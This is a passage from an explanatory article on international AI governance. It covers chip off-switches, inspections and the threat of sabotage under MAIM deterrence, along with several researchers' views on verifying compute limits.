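Countries would have good reasons to be wary of off-switches. A hacker might hijack one, or a government might use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. China's reaction to talk of remote shutdown in Nvidia chips suggests how it might receive an American design. The parties would probably have to design and build the switches together, and agree on who could order a shutdown and on what evidence.

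Off-switches, inspectors and existing footholds would be of little use against a secret site. If spies found such a site, the enforcer might have to rely on diplomatic pressure, sanctions or force to stop the work there.

Hendrycks and Khoja think wary governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason, and they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state must be able to detect a forbidden activity before it can threaten sabotage over it, and it needs inspections to do so. He suggests that states could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI work, though he expects governments to resist such blackmail and thinks any transparency they conceded would need careful checking.

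Delaney would prefer to set the limits earlier, on the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe factories and large buildings more easily than the progress of a training run, so an enforcer would need less hidden access to detect a breach. It would also have more time to respond, since most large data centres take at least a year to build. Such limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. He recommends funding verification research whether or not one favours MAIM, because it would let governments enforce a pause if they later decided they needed one.
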